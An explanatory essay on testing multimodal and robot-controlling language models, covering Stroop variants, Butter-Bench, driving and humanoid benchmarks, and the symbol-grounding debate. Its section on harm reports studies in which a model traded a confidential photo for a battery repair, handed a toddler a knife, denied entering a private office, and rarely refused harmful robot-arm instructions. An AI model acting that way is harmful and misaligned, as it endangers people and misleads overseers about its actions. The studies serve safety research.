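A text version of the Stroop test has to state the ink colour in words, so the model chooses between two words instead of looking at a colour and ignoring a word. In the text version in *CogBattery*, models' accuracy fell from 92.6% on matching items to 55.5% on conflicting ones, while people's fell from 97.6% to 92.5%. Models gave the distracting word 33 percentage points more often than people did, but models with at least 27 billion parameters gave it only 9 points more often. Text also removes the time pressure, and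 people often show the effect by answering more slowly. A model's response time is a poor substitute because it depends on output length and server load.

*Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) used real images, 10 in which the word's meaning matched its colour and 90 in which they conflicted. Most models did much worse on the conflicting images. The researchers deliberately left the question, "What color is the word in this image?", ambiguous, so a model that answered "red" may have taken it to be about the word's meaning. Rewording the question for one model changed the size of the interference but did not remove it. A clearer test would ask for the ink colour. It would also use equal numbers of matching and conflicting images, because with ten matching images one mistake lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

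The order of the images can also affect results. People handle a conflicting item better just after another conflicting item, an effect that *Conflict Adaptation in Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls a signature of human cognitive control. Testing a model for this effect requires several items in one conversation. Starting a new conversation for each image keeps earlier items from influencing a measurement of the basic effect of conflict.

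A tool for cropping images changes the task again. If the model enlarges a small part of one letter, it sees the colour without the word. With a code interpreter, it can read the colour value of a pixel. A correct answer then shows that the model chose a sensible tool, but not that it can ignore the word. A calculator changes a test of base-rate neglect in a similar way. The tester can separate the two abilities by running the same images with no tools, with cropping alone, and with cropping and code.

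Enlarging the shop's photographs is a legitimate part of the job and may reveal a hairline crack that the model missed. It helps only if the tool works on the original file, not a shrunken copy. An improvement could also come from processing the image twice, so the tester should add a condition in which the tool returns the whole image again. The trace should include every cropped image.

### Moving through a simulated arena

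*A little less conversation, a little more action, please* (Mecattaf, Slater and colleagues, 2024) tested models' physical common sense by having them act in Animal-AI, a simulated arena with tasks based on laboratory studies of animals. The model has to reach green and yellow balls while avoiding hazards, and some tasks require it to go round walls, remember a hidden ball or use an object as a tool. The model receives an image and replies with short scripts such as `Turn(90); Go(10);`.

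Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each attempted 40 tasks three times. In an earlier study, 59 children aged 6 to 10 completed the same tasks. The models passed some of the simplest tasks and almost none of the hardest, and the children did better at every level. Adding a worked example to the prompt made no consistent difference.

The comparison favoured the children, who could adjust their movements continuously and learn from one task to the next. The models started each task afresh and could send at most 30 scripts. They received a new image only after each script had finished, so a model that turned 180 degrees could miss a ball 90 degrees to its right. The models' aim was often only slightly off, which suggests that some failures came more from coarse controls than from poor physical reasoning. All three models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current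 models.

### From Butter-Bench to humanoid robots

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tests models on a real robot with deliberately easy controls. The robot resembles a robot vacuum cleaner, and its job is to deliver butter in an office. The model operates it with tools such as `drive`, `take_photo` and `navigate_to`. Each model attempted each task five times, and three people operated the robot remotely with the same tools. The table shows success rates in percent.

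| Task | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 100 | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Notice that the user has moved | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait until the user confirms the pick-up | 67 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Make the whole delivery | 100 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
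| Average | 95 | 40 | 37 | 30 |

Reading the traces changes how some scores should be interpreted. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 tentatively picked the right bag, turned to get a better view, became disoriented and gave up. The run counts as a failure to identify the bag, although the problem was navigation. The researchers attribute the model's 60% score on route planning to luck, because failed attempts happened to leave the robot closer to its target.

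Newer models do much better on harder machines. *Le dernier modèle d’OpenAI peut opérer un drone pour «surveiller» des individus* (Bloj, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first model to pass a drone test by Andon Labs, the company behind Butter-Bench. In *DrivingBench*, by Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler, models drive a real Toyota round a course of cones, with a person ready to brake. GPT-6 Astra completed 49% of the course on its first attempt and all of it on its second. Claude Fable 5.1 reached 45% on its third attempt. Each model makes its attempts in one continuous conversation, so its best score includes what it learned from earlier failures. The first attempt is the better measure of how a model drives without practice.

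In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), models control a simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks. They practise each task five times, keep their notes and code, and are then tested on ten new scenes. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71.0 out of 100 in November, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2 at 57.5. A score of 100 means complete success on every task, not human performance. GPT-6.2 Astra played a melody on a toy piano perfectly, but no model got any laundry to stay in the washing machine. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that language models now hold the top two places in its index of robot-control systems, above systems built specifically for robots.

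### Harm caused by misperception

A robot's behaviour matters more as models get better at controlling it, but it is harder to interpret because a model may misread what it sees. Sharrock and colleagues led models to believe that the robot's battery was low and its charger broken, then offered a repair in exchange for a photograph of a confidential document. Claude Opus 4.1 sent the image, but it may not have recognised the document as confidential.

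*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, raises the same difficulty. It put five Claude models in six everyday situations. In text, the models nearly always behaved well. But when controlling a simulated robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. This could be a failure of perception, but misperception can't fully explain why Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these figures don't estimate rates in ordinary use.

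A tester could separate the causes by keeping the robot's tools and replacing the camera image with an accurate text description. If the model still brings the knife when the text mentions a toddler, poor vision isn't the reason. Poor vision is also a less plausible explanation when the instructions are openly harmful. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports on RoboHarm, in which three systems controlling real robot arms explicitly refused in only 22 of 300 trials. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task, so the overall rate of 7% doesn't describe any of the systems well.

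### Whether sensory input grounds words

Some researchers think that images and actions can connect a model's words to the things they describe, which they see as more basic than improving its scores. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad described the symbol grounding problem. As *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) explains, a system that can define its symbols only by other symbols is like a person learning Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Harnad proposed connecting symbols to sensory representations. Bender and Koller later argued that a model trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. On this view, an encoder could give the word "crack" a connection to actual cracks that a plain model lacks.

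Others doubt that a model needs senses for this. Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning comes from how a system's internal states relate to one another, much of which a model can learn from text. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that patterns in which words occur together could be enough if the world caused those patterns in the right way. For example, people write about cracked kettles partly because kettles crack. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also emphasises causal and historical relations between a representation and what it represents.

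*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) borrows a comparison in which models have moved from "reading" to "watching TV", and describes this as a superficial form of embodiment compared with a human life. If grounding requires a body that acts, adding an encoder to a model won't provide that grounding.

Better scores with images can't settle the dispute, because a photograph gives a model facts in addition to any grounding. A text-only model can't reliably report that a particular kettle is cracked unless its input includes that fact. If it does as well with an accurate description as another model does with the photograph, the photograph probably helped by supplying information. A more relevant experiment would train two otherwise identical models, one with images and one without, and compare how they use words in text-only tasks.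 Even if the model trained with images did better, that would show only that images improved its use of words, which Piantadosi and Hill could accept without changing their view of meaning.

Evidence from inside a model bears more directly on the question. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) traced the internal computations that link words to their surroundings in a small artificial setting, and found similar trends with real images and dialogue. It concluded that grounding can emerge in language models. A critic could accept that these computations link words to their surroundings and still deny that this amounts to meaning.

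Robot scores are an especially poor measure of grounding. On Butter-Bench, Gemini ER 1.5, which Google had trained further for reasoning about the physical world, averaged 27%, compared with 40% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lower score probably doesn't mean that the extra training made the model's words less grounded, since Gemini ER 1.5 may have started from a smaller model.
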